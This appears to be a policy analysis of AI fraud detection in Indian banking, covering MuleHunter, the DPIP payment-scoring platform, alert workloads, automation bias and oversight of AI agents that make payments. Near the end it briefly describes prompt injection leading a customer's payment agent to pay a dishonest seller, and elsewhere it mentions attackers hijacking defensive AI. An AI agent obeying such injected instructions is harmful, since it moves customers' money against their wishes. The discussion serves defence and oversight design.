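
Catching every fraud barely changes the share of alerts that are real, but cutting the false alarm rate by 90 per cent raises it to about 8 per cent. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the first detector's alerts take about 840 hours a day to check and the third's about 90.

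A bank can always cut false alarms by raising its threshold, but it will then miss more fraud. The bank in the last row has done this and now misses 40 frauds a day instead of 10. To get the result in the third row, the bank needs a better model or better data. It is therefore hard to judge a detector by its catch rate or its false alarm rate alone.

Real mule cases are about as rare as the frauds in this example. Ashoka University's *Financial Mule Detection* puts true mules at less than 0.0035 per cent of cases and lists the business impact of false alarms as another main difficulty in detecting them. A research centre at the university is working with one of India's largest private lenders on a model to detect mules in real time.

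False alarms do more harm when they lead to debit holds. If the bank in the first row held every payment it flagged and took ten days to clear each legitimate one, it would be holding about 100,000 legitimate payments at any time. It could reasonably hold only the payments with the very highest scores.

### MuleHunter.ai

The RBI Innovation Hub (RBIH), a subsidiary of the central bank, built MuleHunter after consulting banks about how they looked for mule accounts. According to its website, RBIH found that the banks' fixed rules worked slowly and produced many false alarms, so many mule accounts went undetected. Shaktikanta Das, then the RBI's governor, announced the tool on 6 December 2024, according to RBIH's *Spark* newsletter (2025).

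Unlike a transaction monitor, which scores payments, MuleHunter scores accounts. It estimates the probability that each account is a mule from the account's behaviour, its transactions and patterns from real frauds, according to the RBI's *Annual Report* (2026). George's *Reserve Bank to lock suspicious accounts* (2026), an article in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi, lists rapid transfers, money from many sources, internet addresses, devices and fake identity documents among the signals. The bank then does its own checks and decides what to do.

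Moneycontrol (2025) reported that five banks were using the tool, including Canara Bank and AU Small Finance Bank. The number had risen to 26 by the end of March 2026 and 29 by late July. The 29 banks are a small fraction of India's nearly 2,000 insured banks, but they include several of the largest. In April, M. Nagaraju, then the government's financial services secretary, urged more banks to adopt the tool, according to Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026). The RBI discussed wider use with bank chiefs at its July meeting, IANS reported.

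An RBI official, quoted by Moneycontrol, said that Canara Bank had achieved 95 per cent accuracy in detecting mule accounts with MuleHunter. This could mean several things. Suppose a bank has 10 million accounts and 0.0035 per cent of them, or 350, are mules:

- If accuracy is the share of all accounts that the tool classifies correctly, 95 per cent is poor. A tool that cleared every account would score over 99.99 per cent and catch nobody.
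- If the tool catches 95 per cent of mules and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other accounts, it finds about 330 mules along with 500,000 false alarms.
- If 95 of every 100 accounts it flags turn out to be mules, that is an excellent result, though the bank still needs to know how many mules it missed.

The RBI official probably meant something closer to the last of these, since no bank could work with half a million false alarms, but the figure alone is not enough to confirm it.

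The other much-quoted number, 20,000 mule accounts a month, comes from *'AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month'* (2025), a report by the news agency PTI in The Free Press Journal. Malhotra's quoted words were more general. Rediff's *RBI Governor* reports that he told students the tool had "a good success rate" and that the RBI was close to its interim target of 20 banks. Across 20 banks, the PTI figure would average about 1,000 accounts per bank each month. It would be much more impressive if the banks had confirmed those accounts as mules than if MuleHunter had only flagged them.

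These figures come from the RBI, whose own subsidiary built the tool. They lack a comparison group, so they cannot show how many of the same accounts the old rules would have caught. A bank could find out by running both systems on the same accounts for several months and having each flag the same number. Investigators would then check every flagged account without knowing which system had picked it.

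The RBI could also use the gradual rollout to measure MuleHunter's effect, by comparing banks that adopted it in 2025 with similar banks that adopted it later. It would have to allow for criminals moving their mule accounts to banks without the tool, which would raise losses at those banks and make MuleHunter look more effective than it is.

National fraud totals are a poor substitute for such a test. Deccan Chronicle, citing the RBI, reports 28,836 card and digital payment frauds in 2023-24, 13,332 in 2024-25 and 293 in 2025-26. The second drop accounts for nearly all of the fall in reported bank fraud in 2025-26. A 98 per cent decline in one year is too steep for a tool in 26 banks to explain. A change in what banks count or report seems more likely.

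The fall is also hard to reconcile with figures from I4C, the government's cyber-crime centre. I4C had identified 2.74 million mule accounts and prevented ₹95 billion of fraud, according to ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026). Any estimate of prevented fraud depends on assumptions about what criminals would otherwise have stolen, and this one doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of complaints and police work.

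In August 2026, Parliament's finance committee rejected the government's response on cyber fraud as largely procedural and said the response failed to close gaps in stopping money from leaving through mule accounts, according to Webindia123's *Parliamentary panel rejects govt response on cyber fraud* (2026).

### Scoring payments across banks

Scoring its own accounts does little to help a bank with fraud that involves several banks. AU Small Finance Bank was among the first to use MuleHunter, yet the fraudulent Niyogin payments went through its portal to accounts at nine banks. Even if AU had scored each of its own customers perfectly, it would not have known from those scores which accounts at other banks were mules.

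The Digital Payments Intelligence Platform (DPIP) is meant to fill this gap. In its first phase, banks report suspicious and fraudulent transactions to a shared registry, which other banks can check before they open an account. In the second, an AI model will score each payment as it happens, using the system's data on both payer and recipient. The RBI counted seven banks in the first-phase pilot at the end of March 2026, but Raju said in June that six had joined.

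Raju also said that testing of the second phase was over. The RBI still described the scoring platform as under development and expected to finish it during 2026-27, according to FintechBizNews' *Development Of AI, ML Based Risk-Scoring Platform To Be Over By ’26-27*. So DPIP's AI model has not yet produced results from normal use. The registry is simpler and may help sooner, but if one bank wrongly reports a customer, every bank that consults the registry may run extra checks on that person or refuse them.

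### Intrusion detection and other defences

An intrusion detector uses software on each computer and sensors on the network to record logins, running programs, copied files and connections. A model learns what is normal for each employee and machine, then scores unusual behaviour, such as a payroll clerk's computer connecting to a payment server at 3 a.m. A single odd event may be harmless, so the system groups related events before it alerts the security team. It may also immediately suspend a login or cut a computer off from the network.

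Banks find these detectors harder to evaluate than fraud detectors. Fraud victims usually complain, but an intruder who only copies data may go unnoticed. Banks also have few confirmed break-ins to learn from, so they have to rely partly on simulated attacks.

In several of the autumn thefts, the payment instructions came from a partner firm's genuine account or link, so an intrusion detector at the bank might have flagged nothing. The bank's transaction monitor had a better chance of flagging the payouts as unusual.

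State Bank of India's chairman, Challa Sreenivasulu Setty, said on 3 November that the bank was working on how to use AI against AI-based threats and was coordinating with others through the Indian Banks' Association (IANS, *SBI working on AI-led defences against emerging cyber threats*, 2026). He did not name a system or give a date, so the comment shows the bank's intentions more than its abilities.

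The government has advised banks to use AI to spot suspicious payments and network analytics to trace links between accounts and find groups of mules, according to a reply reproduced by TaxGuru. The same reply reports that in July 2025 police in Surat arrested eight current and former employees of RBL Bank for allegedly helping to source mule accounts in return for money. Software alone may not solve this problem, because an employee who helps a criminal open an account can make its paperwork look sound, and a detector may have little to go on until stolen money arrives.

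### How criminals respond to detectors

Criminals also change their methods. ANI reported that BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, found that over the past two years criminals had moved from overseas mule accounts to Indian ones when taking money from Indian victims. BioCatch attributed the shift to crackdowns on scam centres in South-East Asia, so it isn't evidence that Indian detectors forced criminals to adapt. Even so, a model trained to treat foreign transfers as the main danger would have become less useful. BioCatch recommends tracking customers' behaviour and devices, and sells products that do this.

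A patient criminal can probe an AI detector much as he would probe fixed rules, by sending payments of different sizes through several accounts and noting which payments the bank delays. He can also use a mule account for ordinary shopping and salary payments for a few months so that its history looks normal.

The September draft on debit holds would help criminals a little, because it would require banks to notify customers immediately of a hold. Honest customers need that notice to explain the payment, but criminals can learn from it which trick has failed. Banks can limit the damage by not disclosing which signals raised the risk score.

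Criminals could use the holds to harm innocent people, for instance by sending stolen money to a shopkeeper they want to extort. The monitor might correctly flag the money as stolen but wrongly flag the shopkeeper as complicit. The draft reduced this danger by favouring a hold on the suspect amount alone, with a hold on the whole account as a last resort.

Malhotra's warning about attacks on defensive AI applies here too, because each confirmed alert may become training data for the model's next version. An intruder might also take over the defensive software and use its access, much as the Binance thieves used an internal AI tool.

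### When many banks depend on the same model

In *Emerging Technologies in Finance*, Deputy Governor Rohit Jain (2026) warned on 9 September 2026 that banks might come to rely on a few cloud, technology and model providers, often with overlapping data. In that case, he said, "a common dependency could transmit disruption or error across many institutions". He added that automated systems act faster than people can respond, so banks must be able to detect errors early and contain them.

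RBI governor Das had already warned in October 2024 that heavy reliance on AI could concentrate risk when a few providers dominate the market, according to Reuters' *India cenbank chief warns against financial stability risks* (2024). Bloomberg's *RBI sees common technology providers as financial stability risk* (2026) reports that regulators in the European Union and Britain moved in 2026 to strengthen oversight of critical suppliers such as cloud companies. Most of the institutions in the RBI's June survey already depended on outside vendors for some security work.

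Rabi Mishra, a former executive director of the RBI, is more worried about banks behaving alike. Mishra (2026) argues in *AI in Banking Promises Better Risk Control but New Systemic Faultlines* that if banks use similar data, vendors and models, the same signal may lead them all to sell the same assets or refuse the same borrowers at once. A model can therefore work well at one bank and still make the financial system less stable when many banks use it. He wants regulators to test many institutions together and encourage a variety of models. He also wants banks to audit their vendors and to review important outside models at least every quarter.

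Mishra's examples come mainly from trading and lending, where one bank's reaction can worsen conditions for others. This is less likely in fraud detection, because a bank that blocks a suspicious payment doesn't usually give other banks a reason to block payments too. The more serious problem is that banks using the same model are likely to miss the same frauds.

Suppose stolen money passes through three banks and each bank's detector has a 50 per cent chance of catching it. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the money gets past all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. If all three banks use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at each bank, the money gets through 50 per cent of the time. Real detectors would fall somewhere between these figures, because each bank sees a different part of the route.

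There is still a strong case for shared tools. Jain said in the same speech that payment fraud increasingly crosses between institutions and so requires network-level intelligence and near-real-time information sharing, which DPIP is designed to provide. Pooling also gives a model more cases to learn from. At Ashoka University's rate of less than 0.0035 per cent, a small bank with 100,000 accounts would have three or four mules at most, far too few to train a detector. Such a bank's realistic alternative to a shared model is often a set of fixed rules or no detection at all.

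Sharing data is also less risky than sharing a model. Several banks could train different detectors on the same registry. They would get most of the benefit of pooling without making all the same mistakes. Letting each bank choose its own thresholds, as DPIP plans, preserves only limited variety, because if the common model gives a new kind of fraud a very low score, no practical threshold will catch it. Large banks can afford their own detectors and would do better to keep one alongside the shared score, while small banks could rely mainly on the shared score.

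Another problem is that the RBI promotes MuleHunter to the banks it supervises, and its own subsidiary built the tool. If MuleHunter had a serious flaw, the RBI would have to criticise its own product, and a bank might hesitate to complain. Independent tests with published false alarm rates would make it easier for both the RBI and the banks to point out flaws.

Banks must also plan for failures of shared services. If DPIP stopped producing scores, a bank without another detector would have to choose between letting payments through unscreened and stopping them. A bank that had kept its old rules running could use them until the service returned, though with more false alarms.

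## Whether human judgment in the loop works

If a shared scoring service fails, people at each bank have to decide what to do with the payments that keep arriving. The RBI also wants people involved when the AI is working normally. That could mean several jobs, and a person may do one well and another badly.

### Three ways to involve a person

In one arrangement, the AI proposes an action and a person must approve it before anything happens. In another, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In the loosest, the AI acts within limits a person has set, such as a maximum daily total, and the person reviews the results later. Strictly speaking, only the person who approves actions is "in the loop". Engineers often describe the person who watches as "on the loop", though many people use "in the loop" for both.

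Someone who approves payments before they are sent can prevent a bad one, while someone who monitors them usually sees the first bad payment after it has gone and can stop only those that follow. A preset limit works instantly, but only against the kinds of loss that somebody foresaw.

The RBI's most detailed statement on oversight is its June 2026 draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*. Under the draft, banks can choose human-in-the-loop arrangements, human-on-the-loop arrangements or "other human oversight mechanisms". Whatever they choose, they should also be able to override or switch off the model, and people should periodically review its decisions for anomalies.

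| Arrangement | RBI statements that come closest to it |
|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The April 2026 advisory, at set points in the work of a bank's own AI agents |
| A person watches and can stop the system | Malhotra's call for the ability to intervene and override; the June draft's "kill-switch arrangements" |
| A person sets limits and reviews results later | The 2025 committee's sample checks; Murmu's right of appeal; the June draft's periodic reviews |

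The RBI specifically calls for prior approval only for AI agents, and only at certain points. The bulletin's advice, as reported, is too general to favour any of the three.

The June draft covers 11 classes of institution, including non-banking financial companies of every size, but excludes non-bank payment operators. The Reserve Bank of India invited comments until 24 July and does not appear to have issued a final version.

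The RBI recognises in the draft that oversight can fail. It wants banks to take account of automation bias and "decision fatigue", to choose overseers who know enough to challenge a model, and to learn from their record of overrides and near misses. But it sets no standard for how many of a model's errors those overseers should catch.

### How well people check a machine's work

The Niyogin theft, in which staff approved payments without properly checking them, shows that human approval can fail even without an AI adviser. An AI recommendation can make this lapse more likely, because the approver may assume the payment has already been checked.

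Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A bank analyst who releases a stolen payment on the AI's recommendation makes an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to fix in fraud detection, because an analyst working through alerts never sees the frauds the detector missed.

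The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Labelling data is very different from stopping a theft, but the finding about effort is useful to a bank. If an analyst can release a payment with one click but must write a paragraph to keep it on hold, this design encourages release.

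Older experiments found similar problems in more serious settings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files with or without a computer-generated risk score. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

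These results may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. (Its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the count is approximate.) Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers with no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four that did not used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and three others with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. A fraud analyst has more reason to check carefully than an online worker who wants to finish quickly, although experiments rarely reproduce the fatigue of a long shift.

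A bank also needs to know whether an analyst and a model together do better than whichever of them is better alone. The best general evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

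That pattern makes sense, because a person can improve on a stronger model only by knowing which of its answers to reject, and someone weaker at the task will often reject the wrong ones. In fraud detection, a model is probably better at comparing a payment with millions of others, but an analyst can phone the customer, which the model usually can't do. Analysts are therefore likely to add most when they bring in new information, and least when they form a second opinion from the same data as the model.

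Explanations are a popular remedy for overreliance on AI, but the evidence for them is mixed. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can make people rely on an AI even more, and they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst can check a fraud alert that lists 30 payments from strangers in the past hour by opening the account, but has nothing to check if the alert cites only an "unusual pattern".

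Another remedy is to have people commit to a decision before they see the AI's. This reduces over-reliance, but *ContextBuddy* (2025) cautions that such techniques can make people rely on AI too little, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust it. Its designers gave people investigating intrusion alerts the evidence for and against each type of attack, but no recommendation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several ways of helping people judge an AI they knew to be usually but not always right, and concluded that meaningful help was difficult to provide.

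A bank also cannot assume that a second AI would be a more sceptical reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* applied the same ideas to language models that look for flaws in code using a conventional scanner, and tested whether the models relied too heavily on the scanner's reports that code was safe.

There is less evidence on security staff, and even less on fraud analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how the presentation of a model's confidence affects whether analysts escalate an alert, particularly where one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. Fraud review has the same imbalance between mistakes. No controlled study of fraud analysts at an Indian bank appears to exist.

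The most realistic recent study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), took place in a security operations centre, where analysts watch a company's network. The researchers worked there and saw analysts repeatedly collect evidence from several systems, then make decisions using knowledge of the organisation that was not recorded in any of them. They built an AI companion that gathered the evidence and drafted the report but left the decision to the analyst. Experienced analysts could choose whether to use it during the last four months of the study, so the results are better evidence that such a tool fits the job than that a tired or inexperienced analyst would catch an error in its draft.

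### An invented example of workload

The invented bank's detector raises 10,090 alerts a day, of which 90 are real frauds. Checking each alert for five minutes takes about 841 hours a day, or 105 eight-hour shifts. If alerts arrive evenly around the clock, the bank needs about 35 analysts at work at any moment. If each analyst works five days a week, the bank has to employ about 147 people for this task, before allowing for holidays or illness.

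An analyst in this bank checks 96 alerts in a shift and on average sees fewer than one real fraud. Someone who released every payment without reading anything would be right 99.1 per cent of the time. People who see so many false alarms learn to ignore the machine, which is the opposite danger to automation bias. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, reports that overloaded security analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for the ones marked severe, and relying too heavily on the tool's severity score. An attacker who learns which alerts analysts skip can go unnoticed by triggering only those.

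The analysts can still be worthwhile. Suppose that, among the alerts, they recognise 80 per cent of the frauds and wrongly keep 2 per cent of the legitimate payments on hold. The bank then stops 72 frauds a day instead of 90, but blocks only 200 legitimate payments instead of 10,000. Most banks would accept that trade-off. However, the analysts cannot increase the number of frauds stopped, because they can only release payments the detector has held and never see the ones it let through.

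If an AI companion assembled the evidence and cut each check from five minutes to two, the same alerts would need 42 shifts a day instead of 105. A detector that raised a tenth as many false alarms would help more. Even at five minutes a check, the work would fall to about 11 shifts a day, and analysts would have a better reason to stay attentive.

Small lenders could not afford the 147 analysts, and many could not afford a better detector either. Business Standard described a shortage of security chiefs, which suggests that these lenders would also struggle to hire skilled reviewers. In its June draft, the RBI mentions manual intervention as one possible fallback if a model fails. In payment screening, people could realistically review only the largest or most unusual payments.

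A bank could measure its reviewers by slipping test cases with known answers into the queue. If each analyst saw one or two invented frauds per shift, the bank would learn how many they catch and at what hour they start to miss them. The bank could also count how often reviewers change their first judgement after reading the AI's explanation, as *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) did with participants in a study of security alerts. With test cases, the bank could see whether those changes were usually for the better. A board would learn far more from these figures than from a statement that a human is in the loop.

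### An invented example of speed

Suppose an attacker controls a lender's link to its bank and sends one transfer of ₹50,000 every second. The detector flags the first transfer and an analyst picks up the alert at once. By the time the five-minute review ends, 300 transfers worth ₹1.5 crore (₹15 million) have gone through. If the alert first waits 20 minutes in a queue, the loss reaches ₹7.5 crore.

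This is a serious objection to relying on a person who watches the system and can stop it. It doesn't apply to prior approval, since no payment would leave without a signature, but the bank would then have to approve every genuine loan payment too. Attackers can also adjust their speed to the type of oversight. They would send everything at once if someone were only watching, but they might slip a few payments in among hundreds, as they did at Niyogin, if someone had to approve each one.

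Some of the thefts of autumn 2026 were slow enough for a person to stop. At VK Venture, the thieves made a transfer about every 100 seconds, and the transfers averaged about ₹350,000. If the bank's monitor had flagged the first transfer and an analyst had stopped the rest five minutes later, the loss would have been about ₹1 million instead of ₹19.8 million. But an analyst would have had to be on duty and free, which is less likely on the weekends and holidays that attackers preferred.

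### Hold first, then decide

The usual reply to the speed problem is to have software stop payments automatically and let people decide whether to release them. In the hypothetical attack, the bank could cap transfers over the link at ₹1 million in any ten minutes. The attacker would reach the cap after 20 seconds, and the system would hold all further transfers, so the loss wouldn't grow while an analyst reviewed them. An attacker who knew the cap and stayed just below it could still take almost ₹6 million an hour, so the bank would also need a daily limit and an alert for traffic that stays close to the cap.

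People then make the decisions that can wait. They release held payments after checking them, grant exceptions (for example, to a lender that pays out most of its loans before a festival) and decide whether to shut the link down. A person should make the shutdown decision because a shutdown hurts honest borrowers immediately, and a criminal might even provoke one on purpose. A bank could still let the machine close a link for a few minutes while staff find someone to make the decision.

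This arrangement combines all three kinds of oversight. A person sets the cap beforehand, can stop the system, and must approve each release. It also makes automation bias somewhat useful, because an analyst who does nothing leaves the money where it is. That benefit disappears if the system releases payments automatically after a time limit, because payments would then go through whenever an overworked team fell behind.

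Holding flagged payments delays honest customers. At the invented bank, the detector flags about 111 legitimate payments for every fraud it catches. If an average fraud takes ₹50,000 and a hold always saves the whole amount, holding every flagged payment is worthwhile only if the delay costs each honest customer less than about ₹450. With the better detector, which flags 11 legitimate payments per fraud caught, the limit rises to about ₹4,500.

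Holds are much harder to justify for small payments. The average UPI payment is about ₹1,300, and if frauds were that size, the first detector's holds would have to cost each honest customer less than ₹12 to be worthwhile. A customer kept waiting at a shop counter for five minutes would probably value the delay at more than that. A bank can more easily justify brief holds on large transfers to new recipients than on everyday purchases such as groceries, and it should also be readier to hold money leaving through a lender's bulk payment link.

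Averages also don't show which customers a delay hurts most. A held payment may be a hospital deposit or a loan instalment due that day. The RBI's September draft gave customers time to explain suspected mule transactions, which helps in a dispute over a frozen account but not when a hospital is waiting for a deposit. For urgent cases, a bank needs staff who answer quickly and can release the money themselves. In the June draft, the RBI wants customers dealing with an AI system to be able to switch to a person on request, but it does not specify how soon that person should respond.

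### Who answers for the decision

The RBI would have reason to keep people involved even if they did not improve accuracy, because somebody has to answer to a customer whose money has gone or whose account is frozen. In April, Swaminathan said that banks could not outsource accountability to machines, according to Moneylife's *Don’t Let AI Turn Finance into a ‘Black Box’* (2026). The June draft applies the same principle to models that banks buy from vendors. ThePrint reports that the draft places responsibility with the board of directors.

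But people can be accountable for a model without approving every payment. Under the draft, each model should have a named owner, a validator who did not build it, and someone who approved its use. A board committee should approve the riskiest models. If a fraud detector starts freezing honest shopkeepers' accounts, the people responsible for it can explain why they accepted its false alarm rate and how they handled complaints, while an analyst who had five minutes for one alert out of 96 can explain very little.

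*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets a stricter test, which requires a system's actions to be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An analyst who clicks "release" may be able to influence the system without understanding it, and a director who signs a policy may be able to do neither. The people who choose the thresholds are the most likely to meet this test, provided they see the results.

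A bank may keep a person in the loop mainly to have someone to blame. If it sets a target of 96 alerts a shift and then disciplines an analyst for missing a fraud, it moves responsibility to the employee with the least control. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes the related point that European law requires the makers of AI systems to enable awareness of automation bias, though much of the bias comes from motivation and working conditions that the organisation using the system controls. The RBI's draft handles this better because it asks the bank itself to take account of automation bias and fatigue. It can do less about badly designed software, because the RBI mostly has to influence the makers through their contracts with banks.

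### When a customer's own AI agent pays

AI agents complicate oversight and accountability. In September, State Bank of India's chairman said banks would need clear frameworks as agents moved from recommending decisions to carrying them out, according to IANS's *Agentic AI could drive banking efficiencies as adoption scales* (2026). Swaminathan discussed the same shift in a speech that the RBI published on 7 December 2026, and asked whether accountability would remain clear when machines had more autonomy.

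IANS reports that he gave the example of a customer who asks an AI assistant to analyse the month's spending. If the assistant has the customer's login details, it can also buy something or move money, whether or not the customer meant to allow it. He therefore asked how a bank could recognise a payment that the customer never intended.

A bank usually can't tell from the customer's credentials alone whether the customer wanted a payment. A password or one-time code shows only that whoever sent the instruction had access to the account. The bank might notice that software is operating the app because the clicks come too fast or too regularly, but this would also flag an AI agent paying a bill that the customer asked it to pay. An unusual amount or recipient is a better clue, though customers often make unusual payments on purpose.

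Swaminathan said banks must establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits, and let customers monitor, restrict or withdraw its authority. In practice, a bank could give the agent its own credentials, so the bank knows who is acting, and attach a mandate to them. For example, a customer might allow the agent to pay one electricity company up to ₹3,000 a month until March. The bank would refuse anything outside that mandate, or ask the customer to confirm it on a screen that shows the recipient and amount and that the agent cannot operate.

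The bank would then check the payment against recorded permission, which is much easier than guessing at intention. This resembles the RBI's April advice on a bank's own agents, with the customer as approver. The problem of approvers not reading requests also returns, because a customer who gets ten a day may soon confirm them all. The mandate should therefore cover routine payments, and confirmations should be rare enough that customers read them.

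Some unwanted payments would still get through. A criminal could use prompt injection to make the agent send a harmful payment within its mandate, such as one to a dishonest seller on a shopping site the customer has approved. Customers may also keep giving agents their ordinary passwords because it is easier, which would leave the bank with the same problem as before. Banks could discourage this by making the separate credentials simple to set up and by blocking known agents from ordinary logins.

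Swaminathan wanted safeguards to advance with greater autonomy, which he did not want banks to resist. He said that institutions "cannot delegate responsibility for the consequences" of tasks they hand to technology. That principle is clear when the agent belongs to the bank. But when the customer chose the agent, a technology company built it and the bank only carried out a correctly authenticated instruction, each of the three can blame another. His remarks, as IANS reports them, do not settle who should bear the loss.
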